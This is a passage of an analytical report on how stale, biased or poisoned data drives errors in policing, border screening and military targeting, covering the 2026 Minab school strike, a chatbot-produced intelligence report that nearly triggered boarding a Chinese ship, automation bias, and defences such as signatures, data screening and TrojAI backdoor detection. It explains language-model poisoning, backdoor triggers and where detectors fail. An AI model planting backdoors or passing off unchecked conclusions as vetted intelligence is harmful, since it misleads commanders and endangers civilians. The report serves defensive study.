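Chance can change district A's actual share of the records. If the police record one crime at a time and adjust the patrols after each, A's share will probably settle somewhere between 50% and 70%, with no tendency to move towards the correct 50%. If they instead send every patrol to the district with more records, A's share rises from 60% to 80% after one month (160 records to 40) and to 87% after two (260 to 40).

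Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process mathematically as drawing coloured balls from an urn. They showed that even a small real difference in crime between districts can eventually send all the patrols to one of them. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but does not remove it. The solution is to give less weight to crimes found where police were more likely to patrol. In the example, dividing 60 records by a patrol share of 0.6 and 40 records by 0.4 gives 100 crimes in each district. This correction requires an agency to record where it patrolled as well as what it found.

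Lum and Isaac (2016) suggested in *To Predict and Serve?* that biased data can be a problem in practice. They applied a published version of the PredPol policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The simulated patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol replied that it did not use its software to predict drug crime. The objection is relevant because police usually discover drug offences themselves, whereas victims report most burglaries, so drug records depend more on where police patrol.

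*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles. It found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when an algorithm chose patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' choices did, but both may have relied on the same biased records, and the trial did not follow the feedback loop over several years.

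Armed forces can create the same loop when they send drones to areas with many earlier detections. An area without flights produces no detections, so it looks quiet on a map that shows only detections. If the map also showed where drones have flown, its users could tell quiet areas from areas that no drone has searched.

### Rare threats and many false alarms

Even an unbiased system produces mostly false alerts when real threats are rare enough. Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass through a border, and 100 of them are real threats. The system detects 95% of the threats and raises a false alarm for 0.5% of everyone else:

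- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts
- 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 false alerts

Only 95 of about 5,095 alerts, or 1.9%, are correct. An officer would have to examine about 54 people to find one threat, and five threats would pass without an alert. In general, if $p$ is the share of travellers who are threats, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the probability that an alert is correct is:

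$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of correct alerts only from 1.9% to 2.0%, but lowering the false alarm rate to 0.05% would increase it to about 16%. In their ruling on air passenger data, EU judges were also concerned about false matches.

A very low false alarm rate is possible for some tasks. According to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the London police's live face recognition in 2024–25 were correct, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. At that rate, a million travellers would produce about three false alerts. But this system only looks for faces on a list, and an officer can check a match on the spot. An officer can't check a prediction that someone might be dangerous in the same way, because there is no photo to compare with the traveller.

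Now suppose that the travellers belong to two groups with the same share of threats and the same detection rate, but unequal false alarm rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Real threats | 80 | 20 |
| False alarm rate | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| True alerts | 76 | 19 |
| False alerts | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| Correct alerts | 3.7% | 0.6% |

The average false alarm rate is still 0.5%, but group B, a fifth of the travellers, accounts for 60% of the false alarms. An alert about someone in group B is also much weaker evidence than one about someone in the other group, although the officer's screen may show the same warning for both. If the agency stores each alert as a sign of suspicion and later trains the system on those records, the system will learn to rate group B as more dangerous.

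NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group but causes more misses in all groups. A system usually cannot use a separate threshold for each group because the identity of the person in the photo is unknown. An agency needs test results for each group to discover the problem, and producing them may require sensitive personal data.

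### How an adversary can use a known bias

Published error rates help buyers choose software, but an adversary can also use them to pick an impostor from a group with a high false match rate. High false match rates usually harm innocent people, but they help an impostor at a gate that opens when a face matches any expected passenger. Suppose ten passengers on a flight belong to the same group as the impostor. The chance of a false match with at least one of them is about 0.06% at Grother's rate of 1 in 16,000, and about 13% at the rate of 1 in 72. NIST mentions the risk of such a stowaway and notes that the bias then harms the airline and the immigration records.

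Attackers who want to avoid detection can recruit people the system tends to overlook. They do not need to know how the software works if they can observe who gets stopped. Chakrabarti and Strauss made this argument about US passenger screening in *Carnival Booth* (2002) and concluded that profiling could be less secure than random searches. The bias can also protect an attacker who belongs to the group that receives too many alerts, because officers who find that only one in 159 alerts about group B is correct may stop taking them seriously.

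Feedback can prolong the effects of a brief deception. If someone adds 20 false crime reports to district A in the earlier example, its total rises from 60 to 80 and its share from 60% to 67%. Under the same patrol rule, the expected share stays at 67% after the false reports stop, and district B remains less protected. Deleting the 20 reports later would not fully correct the data, because the extra patrols would already have produced genuine records in A.

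Adversaries can also exploit proxy labels. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people using an operative's old phone. A militant who knows this can give away a phone to direct suspicion at its new owner.

Checking some people or places at random makes a bias harder to exploit, because nobody can be sure of avoiding a check. It also produces records about people and places that the system would otherwise ignore. Random checks find fewer threats per search than checks guided by a good forecast, but without them an agency has little evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

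## How wrong data becomes a decision

Bad data does harm only when somebody acts on it, and several people have usually had a chance to notice the error before then. In the 2026 war with Iran, everyone who could have stopped one outdated record from being used failed to do so, and a false intelligence report almost got through as well.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times based on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News also cites death tolls from Iranian state media (at least 168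 children and 14 teachers) and Amnesty International (156 people, including 120 children).

The Pentagon has not published its report, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. What is known about the causes comes mainly from unnamed officials and commercial satellite images. In all of these accounts, the record was out of date, and no adversary had corrupted the data.

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Straight Arrow News, satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Bloomberg investigation describes an image from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Anyone who bought a picture of the site could therefore have seen the change about eight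 years before the strike.

An American analyst did see it. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst entered remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official database that the US armed forces use to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. If so, even those images may have shown the playground.

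The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office wrote in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, yet Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats it as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. One wrong entry can therefore put a school on the target list and also keep it off the no-strike list.

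Commanders may have known that some of the data was old. According to Straight Arrow News, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records on Iran needed review. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them cited "expediency" and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds from the same CNN report that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. That order makes sense for missile launchers, which can move within hours, but the use of a building can also change while it stays in place.

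US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large attack had shortened the time for finalising the target list. That left little time to update records, and updating them properly is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets there. If 1% of the records behind the first day's strikes had been wrong in the same way as the one for Minab, about ten strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place.

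### What the staff expected of Maven

Central Command loaded the Minab site into Palantir's Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some personnel relied too much on its AI. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why.

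Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir may well be right about who was responsible, but an officer who believes that the software has already checked a record has less reason to check it again.

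The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. Commanders who set aside warnings knew the data was old, but staff who waited for a warning from Maven presumably did not. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people, or if the warnings appeared in one program but not the other.

Two further checks were available, but neither was mandatory. One is target vetting, in which officials assess the intelligence behind a target, including any new images and disagreements about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that omitting it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Central Command did vet targets before the war. The other check is a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the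 Minab site, and it is unclear whether a reviewer would have raised concerns.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The wrong entry was older than Maven's role in the war, and a list that people compiled by hand from the same database could also have included the school. The stronger criticism of the software is that it made a very large target list possible at short notice, and that some of its users took its output as a sign that the data was sound.

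Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so another program that draws on them could repeat an error Maven has found. Central Command has added more open-source intelligence, which might have revealed a school that operated openly, but planted web pages could make it misleading.

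As of 22 November, the government had still not stated the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. The investigators had submitted their findings in April. In July, Democratic senators demanded that the administration release them within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes doing everything feasible to verify a target as a duty under the laws of war. In November, the House of Representatives blocked a resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that cited the cuts to civilian-harm staff, according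 to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026).

### The report about a Chinese ship

Unlike the Minab record, which had once described a real military site, the claim that US forces nearly acted on in spring 2026 had never been true. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

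A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open sources and misidentified the material on board. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the chatbot concluded the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

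Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had produced its contents, and stopped the operation. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says officials examined the underlying information only shortly before the planned boarding. Nobody has disclosed what the ship was really carrying, whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, or what checks the report had passed.

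This was a model error, and none of the accounts mentions a planted document or an intruder. The commander would have had difficulty distinguishing it from an attack, because a chatbot misled by a planted document could have produced the same report.

The second use of AI mattered because it hid the fact that the claim came from a chatbot. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen can see its source, but when the same claim has the headings and wording of an ordinary intelligence report, the reader will tend to assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence. Writing such a report used to take some work with the sources, so the format was modest evidence of care, but a program can now produce it without that work.

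The late check prevented a boarding, but it depended on someone deciding to look again. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching them. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil service within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. Even if only one prompt in a million led to a serious error that nobody noticed, there would be dozens of them.

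### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output with too little checking, even when other information contradicts it. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice from the machine. The staff who expected Maven to flag stale records risked an error of omission, while the analyst who accepted the chatbot's conclusion about the ship made an error of commission.

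In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid fails. Students had to watch a set of instruments during a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

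Professionals are also susceptible. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
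| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Some of those X-rays may have been harder to read, so the suggestion may not account for the whole gap.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied a task closer to a military decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and let them change their answer after receiving advice. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Brief training could therefore move someone from distrust to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without an officer's access to other intelligence or responsibility for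 the result.

Telling people to be careful is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 research review that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. One reason is that checking seldom finds an error. If a system is right 98% of the time, an officer who checks 50 outputs will find one error on average. After several days without finding any, the officer has learned from experience to see the checks as a waste of time, and has an obvious reason to drop them when under pressure to approve many targets.

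The 98% figure can also mislead because errors are rarely spread evenly. A system may be right about nearly all recently photographed launchers and wrong about many buildings that nobody has looked at for years. Staff who judge it by its overall record will then trust it too much on those buildings.

### Counting one source several times

People who distrust a single report usually look for confirmation, which is valuable only if it comes from a different source. In circular reporting, several reports appear to support each other but all go back to the same source.

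The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Let $H$ be the claim that a certain warehouse holds weapons. Each independent report $r_i$ multiplies the odds of the claim by a factor $L_i$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid r_1,\dots,r_k)}{P(\neg H \mid r_1,\dots,r_k)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times L_1 \times \dots \times L_k, \qquad L_i = \frac{P(r_i \mid H)}{P(r_i \mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose the odds that a warehouse holds weapons are 1 to 20 before any report arrives, a probability of about 5%. A typical source reports weapons in 80% of the warehouses that hold them and, by mistake, in 20% of those that do not. A report of weapons from this source therefore multiplies the odds by a factor of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

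If the odds start at 1 to 20, three independent reports that each multiply them by 4 raise them to 64 to 20, a probability of 76%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they add no evidence, because they would have arrived whether or not the first was right. The odds are then only 4 to 20, a probability of 17%. A commander who requires better than even odds would approve the strike in the first case and refuse it in the second, although the three reports might look the same in both.

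Usually an analyst is unsure whether a report is a copy. Suppose each later report has a 50% chance of being one. If the claim is true, the next report will agree with the first with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each later report then has a factor of only 1.5:

| Second and third reports | Combined factor | Probability that the claim is true |
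|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 76% |
| Each with a 50% chance of being a copy | 9 | 31% |
| Both copies | 4 | 17% |

The difference between 76% and 31% is due entirely to doubt about where the reports came from. Tracing the three reports the analyst already has would help more than collecting more reports of unknown origin.

Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before they used language models. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, according to the presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005. He had invented a story that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Because the reports all came from him, their number was not evidence that anyone else had seen a laboratory.

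Software can make copies harder to recognise. Two reports with the same wording arouse suspicion, but a language model that summarises one report for three offices may word each summary differently. If another model later searches all the offices' files, it can retrieve what appear to be three separate reports. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's answer and the formatted intelligence report were two documents based on one conclusion. If a third office had summarised the report, it would have created a third document.

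The same problem affects reviewers. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, among others, normally review a target. If five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a wrong record and work independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. But if all five look at the same database entry and none looks at a new image, they may have no chance of noticing that the entry is outdated, and five approvals then give no more assurance than one. Several reviews of the building in Minab left its classification unchanged, but the number of reviews alone gave no assurance that the classification was correct.

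### Effects between states

Boarding the Chinese ship would have turned one analyst's mistake into a dispute between two nuclear powers. One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". An armed boarding might not have led to fighting, but China would have had to respond before it could know about the chatbot.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, examines deliberate interference of this kind. It argues that research on AI and strategic stability has concentrated on the effects of working systems and paid little attention to what happens when an enemy disrupts or manipulates them. The study considers the effects on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution, all of which matter in a crisis. A government's threats are less credible if rivals think they can blind its forces, and commanders who no longer trust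 their warning system may ignore a real attack or react too soon to a false alarm.

Attribution, or establishing who caused an event, is difficult here because a manipulated system can look like a broken one. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* predicts that complex military AI will have accidents of its own, which will make foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure. A failure that is equally likely with or without an attacker multiplies the odds of an attack by 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion. What officers conclude will then depend on what they already suspected. If they thought the odds of an attack were 1 to 20, they will still put its probability at about 5%, whereas if they thought in a crisis that the odds were even, they will put it at 50% on the same evidence.

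A covert attacker might welcome this confusion, but a state that has secretly poisoned a rival's model may also be blamed for an accident it did not cause. It would have trouble proving its innocence without revealing the poisoning.

The Atlantic Council argues that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation, but does not create new kinds of vulnerability. It considers people more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computing power, because they can be deceived or biased and may lose skills as they delegate more work. It also argues that the effects of an attack, such as physical damage and casualties, drive escalation, whether or not the attacker used AI. Part of its evidence comes from a workshop in Washington, where participants discussed a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones and preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to stronger responses.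 Workshop participants have time to think and nothing to lose, so their restraint is limited evidence of how governments would respond to a real attack.

The weakness appears to be old. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors did not contain the embassy's correct location. The embassy had moved a few years earlier. No AI was involved, and several reviews missed the mistake, much as in Minab.

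The newer systems are faster and handle more targets. In 1999 the error got through even though the CIA had proposed that one target itself. A command that prepares more than 1,000 targets for a single day has much less time for each, and an error in a shared database can affect many of them at once. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends continuous training in AI, more varied sources of early warning and rehearsed backup systems for passing on information.

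After striking the wrong target, a government also has to convince the other side that it was a mistake. China did not accept the American explanation for the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, although the United States apologised and paid compensation. A full record of where the data came from and who approved the target would make such an explanation easier to believe, but most of that record is secret, and publishing it would show adversaries which databases are out of date.

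## Preventing and detecting corrupted data

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air. Agencies can check for bad data much earlier: when a file arrives, before a model is trained on it, once the model is finished, and before staff act on a record. Every check takes time or money and misses some kinds of bad data.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance logs

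A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Changing one pixel of a satellite image produces a completely different hash, and with modern functions nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An agency can store an image's hash and later compare it with a newly calculated one to see whether the image has changed. It must keep the stored hash separately from the image, because an intruder who can replace both leaves no mismatch.

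A digital signature ties the hash to a secret key. The satellite operator calculates the hash $H(d)$ of the image $d$ and signs it with its private key $k$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(H(d)\big)$$

Anyone with the matching public key can check $\sigma$ against the file they received. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone signed it with another key. A valid signature proves that a holder of the operator's key signed exactly this file, but not that the content is true or that nobody stole the key. If ships signed their AIS messages, an impostor could no longer easily use another ship's identity, but the *Hyperion* could still sign a false position with its own key.

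Provenance logs use hashes to protect a whole history. Each new entry $e_i$ receives a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

The two bars mean that the software joins the pieces before hashing them. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so comparing the latest hash with a copy held elsewhere will reveal the change. After discovering an error, an agency can also use the log to find the models and reports that relied on the faulty record.

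Hashing and signing take little computing power, but staff have to use the system consistently. An analyst who copies a target list into a spreadsheet breaks the chain of verification. A more basic problem is that signatures cannot detect changes made before the data was first signed. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre and its partners, points out that hashes and signatures compare data only with the version that its source published. Data that was already poisoned when the source published it will therefore pass the check.

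### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends all these tools. The US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain also signed it. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) named the Pentagon, operators of national security systems and defence suppliers among the main intended users.

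The guidance covers three risks. The first is the data supply chain, where data from third parties may be wrong on arrival or someone may alter it afterwards. The second is maliciously modified data, under which the agencies also discuss accidental problems such as duplicates and missing descriptions. The third is data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. For example, a feed may switch from miles to kilometres without anyone retraining the model.

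The ten general practices are to use reliable sources and track provenance, check hashes, sign revisions, use trusted computers, control access, encrypt data, store it securely, apply privacy techniques, delete old data securely and reassess the risks regularly. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that none of these is specific to AI. Several, such as encryption and secure deletion, mainly protect secrecy, so an agency could carry them out perfectly and still train a model on false data.

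According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough expired web domains to poison a large image dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. The agencies want the compilers of such datasets to publish a hash of each picture, so that users can discard any picture that no longer matches. This is a cheap and strong defence against attackers who buy old domains, but it also discards pictures that a website has merely resized. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them.

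Neither method works for text that a program collects from the open web, because no trusted original exists. The agencies advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now. They also want model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but a supplier can honestly sign that statement after little checking.

Later experiments cast doubt on the recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" it. The agencies say this works only if there are few poisoned examples. But in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor regardless of how much clean text surrounded them, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

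The agencies' advice on telling drift from an attack is also risky. They suggest that slow changes in performance probably mean drift and abrupt ones probably mean an attack, but a patient attacker can add false data slowly, and a backdoor causes no change until its trigger appears. Monitoring is still worth doing, because drift is common and a model that gets worse needs attention whatever the cause.

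In March 2026, Australia and seven partners, now including Japan, Singapore and South Korea, expanded their guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists new sections on quarantining outside data and testing model performance. In May, CISA and the G7 countries published voluntary guidance on what to include in an "ingredients list" for AI software, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026). Separate guidance on AI agents recommends introducing them in stages under human oversight, according to Edwards's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (2026).

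### Screening training data

A signature cannot show whether a document is poisoned, so developers also have to examine the content. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked it. Typical tests look for duplicates, labels that don't match their images, and examples that differ statistically from the rest.

These tests find carelessly poisoned data, such as a picture of a tank labelled "truck" or a document that ends in gibberish. They miss well-made poisoned examples, which have correct labels, ordinary wording and normal statistics. The connection between a trigger and a behaviour may become visible only when someone compares many examples, and the developer does not know which feature to compare. For instance, an attacker can use a natural feature such as a red car as the trigger, without altering any pictures.

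Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) include that attack in their literature review in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. They also cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the human ratings used to train a language model was enough to cause harmful behaviour. Simple tests for anomalies did not stop it.

Screening can still make an attack more expensive. If an attack needs $n$ poisoned documents in the training data and the filter removes a share $r$ of them, the attacker has to plant:

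$$N = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

If $n = 250$ documents must get past a filter that removes 90%, the attacker needs 2,500. That is perhaps only a nuisance for someone who posts text automatically, but it may be enough to stop an insider who has to alter each file by hand.

Filtering out corrupted data also removes good data. In a collection of 10 million documents, a filter with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100,000 good documents. Reading each for a minute would take almost 1,700 hours, so developers are likely to delete them unread. The filter will tend to flag unusual documents, and an intelligence service may particularly need those, such as the first pictures of a new vehicle.

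### Splitting the data and voting

Another defence limits how much each training example can affect the result, on the assumption that some poisoned examples will get through. The developer divides the training data into, say, 50 separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new picture. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model.

Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, each poisoned example takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. After $m$ poisoned examples, the winner is still ahead if:

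$$v_1 - m > v_2 + m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m < \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}$$

If 35 models output "tank" and 15 output "truck", $m$ must be less than 10, so nine poisoned examples cannot change the result, whatever they contain. Ten could produce a tie. None of the other defences in this section gives such a guarantee.

The guarantee depends on how the developer divides the data. Adding an example must not move the others to different parts, or it could affect many models. The developer can prevent this by using each example's own hash to assign it to a part. Replacing an example then counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two models.

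The main problem is the number of models required. To withstand 250 poisoned examples, the winner must lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer needs more than 500 models even if they all agree. If the votes split 70 to 30, as in the example, the developer needs more than 1,250 models. The Dutch vehicle dataset had 1,456 pictures, which is about 29 per model for 50 models and fewer than three per model for 501. Models trained on so few pictures would make many mistakes even without an attack.

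Training 50 models on a fiftieth of the data each can take little more computing than training one model on all of it, but every new picture then has to go through all 50. The worst case assumes that a single poisoned example can take over a whole model, which will rarely happen. An attacker who scatters 250 poisoned examples at random across the 50 parts of the data gets about five into each.

Voting does not help if the models share a fault. If all 50 began as copies of the same ready-made model, a backdoor in that model can affect every vote. The models will also agree on a wrong answer if the labels were wrong throughout, or if a good decoy deceives them all.

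Both sets of joint guidance recommend using groups of models, but in a looser form that doesn't provide this guarantee. NCSC-NZ suggests training models on different datasets and investigating any whose outputs differ from the rest, but considers this too expensive for low-risk uses. For a military vehicle detector, a few models from separate suppliers may be more realistic than 500 small ones.

### The TrojAI programme

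Agencies often buy a finished model and never see its training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore focused its TrojAI program, which ran from 2020, on finding backdoors in the model itself. NIST and other testers trained clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams then submitted software that had to tell the two kinds apart.

Two methods did best. The first, weight analysis, examines a model's parameters without running the model. The team calculates statistics, such as the average and largest parameter in each layer, for many models it knows to be clean or backdoored, and trains a simple classifier on these statistics. In most rounds, this took less than an hour for the whole test set. But the method requires suitable reference models, and it gets less accurate as models grow because the backdoor can spread over more parameters.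 If the buyer also has the clean model that the supplier adapted, the differences between the two are much easier to examine.

The second method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the behaviour. For each label $y'$ that an attacker might have chosen, the software looks for a small change $t$ that makes the model give that label to ordinary pictures:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} \sum_{x} L\big(f_\theta(x \oplus t),\, y'\big) + \lambda \lVert t \rVert$$

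The last term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost everything "truck", and no other label can be triggered so easily, the model probably has a backdoor. The method generally handles large models better, but it is slow. Several older programs took 50 hours on average to scan one object detector, when the rules allowed ten minutes. A program from Purdue University took a few hundred seconds because it searched only the most promising labels and places.

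Reese and colleagues measure success by the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table shows one team's scores for weight analysis and the best score in each round for trigger inversion. The two columns do not always cover the same rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
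|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | – | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents that learn a simple game by trial and error | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

As with alerts at a border, most of a detector's alarms can be false when real cases are rare, even if the detector scores well in tests. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If half the models have backdoors, roughly as in several of the tests, 90% of its alarms are correct, but that falls to about 8% if only one model in 100 has a backdoor.

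The perfect score for large language models came from easier tests than the attacks Reese and colleagues warn about. They call these models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection obsolete. The tested models were adapted versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and their backdoors produced a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. The winning program searched for that sentence by trying each possible first word and checking whether the model continued with unusual certainty. A backdoor that writes different faulty code each time would have no fixed sentence for the program to find.

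Less reliable backdoors were also harder to detect. The testers ran the four best detectors, all of which had previously scored 1.00, on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. In an earlier test on smaller question-answering models, unreliable backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05, so the problem is not universal. Unreliable backdoors still matter because an attacker may need only one success. For example, the rare-trigger backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked on about a tenth of prompts.

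### Poor transfer and accidental backdoors

The detectors did not transfer well. Most could not run on a different kind of model, and adapting a method from images to language took the teams a lot of work. Some also failed on other models of the same kind. The testers tried detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds on the other two. One team's program did well on the second of these rounds but poorly on the first and third. Other teams' later programs transferred better, so practice helped, but an agency should not rely on a detector that nobody has tested on models like its own.

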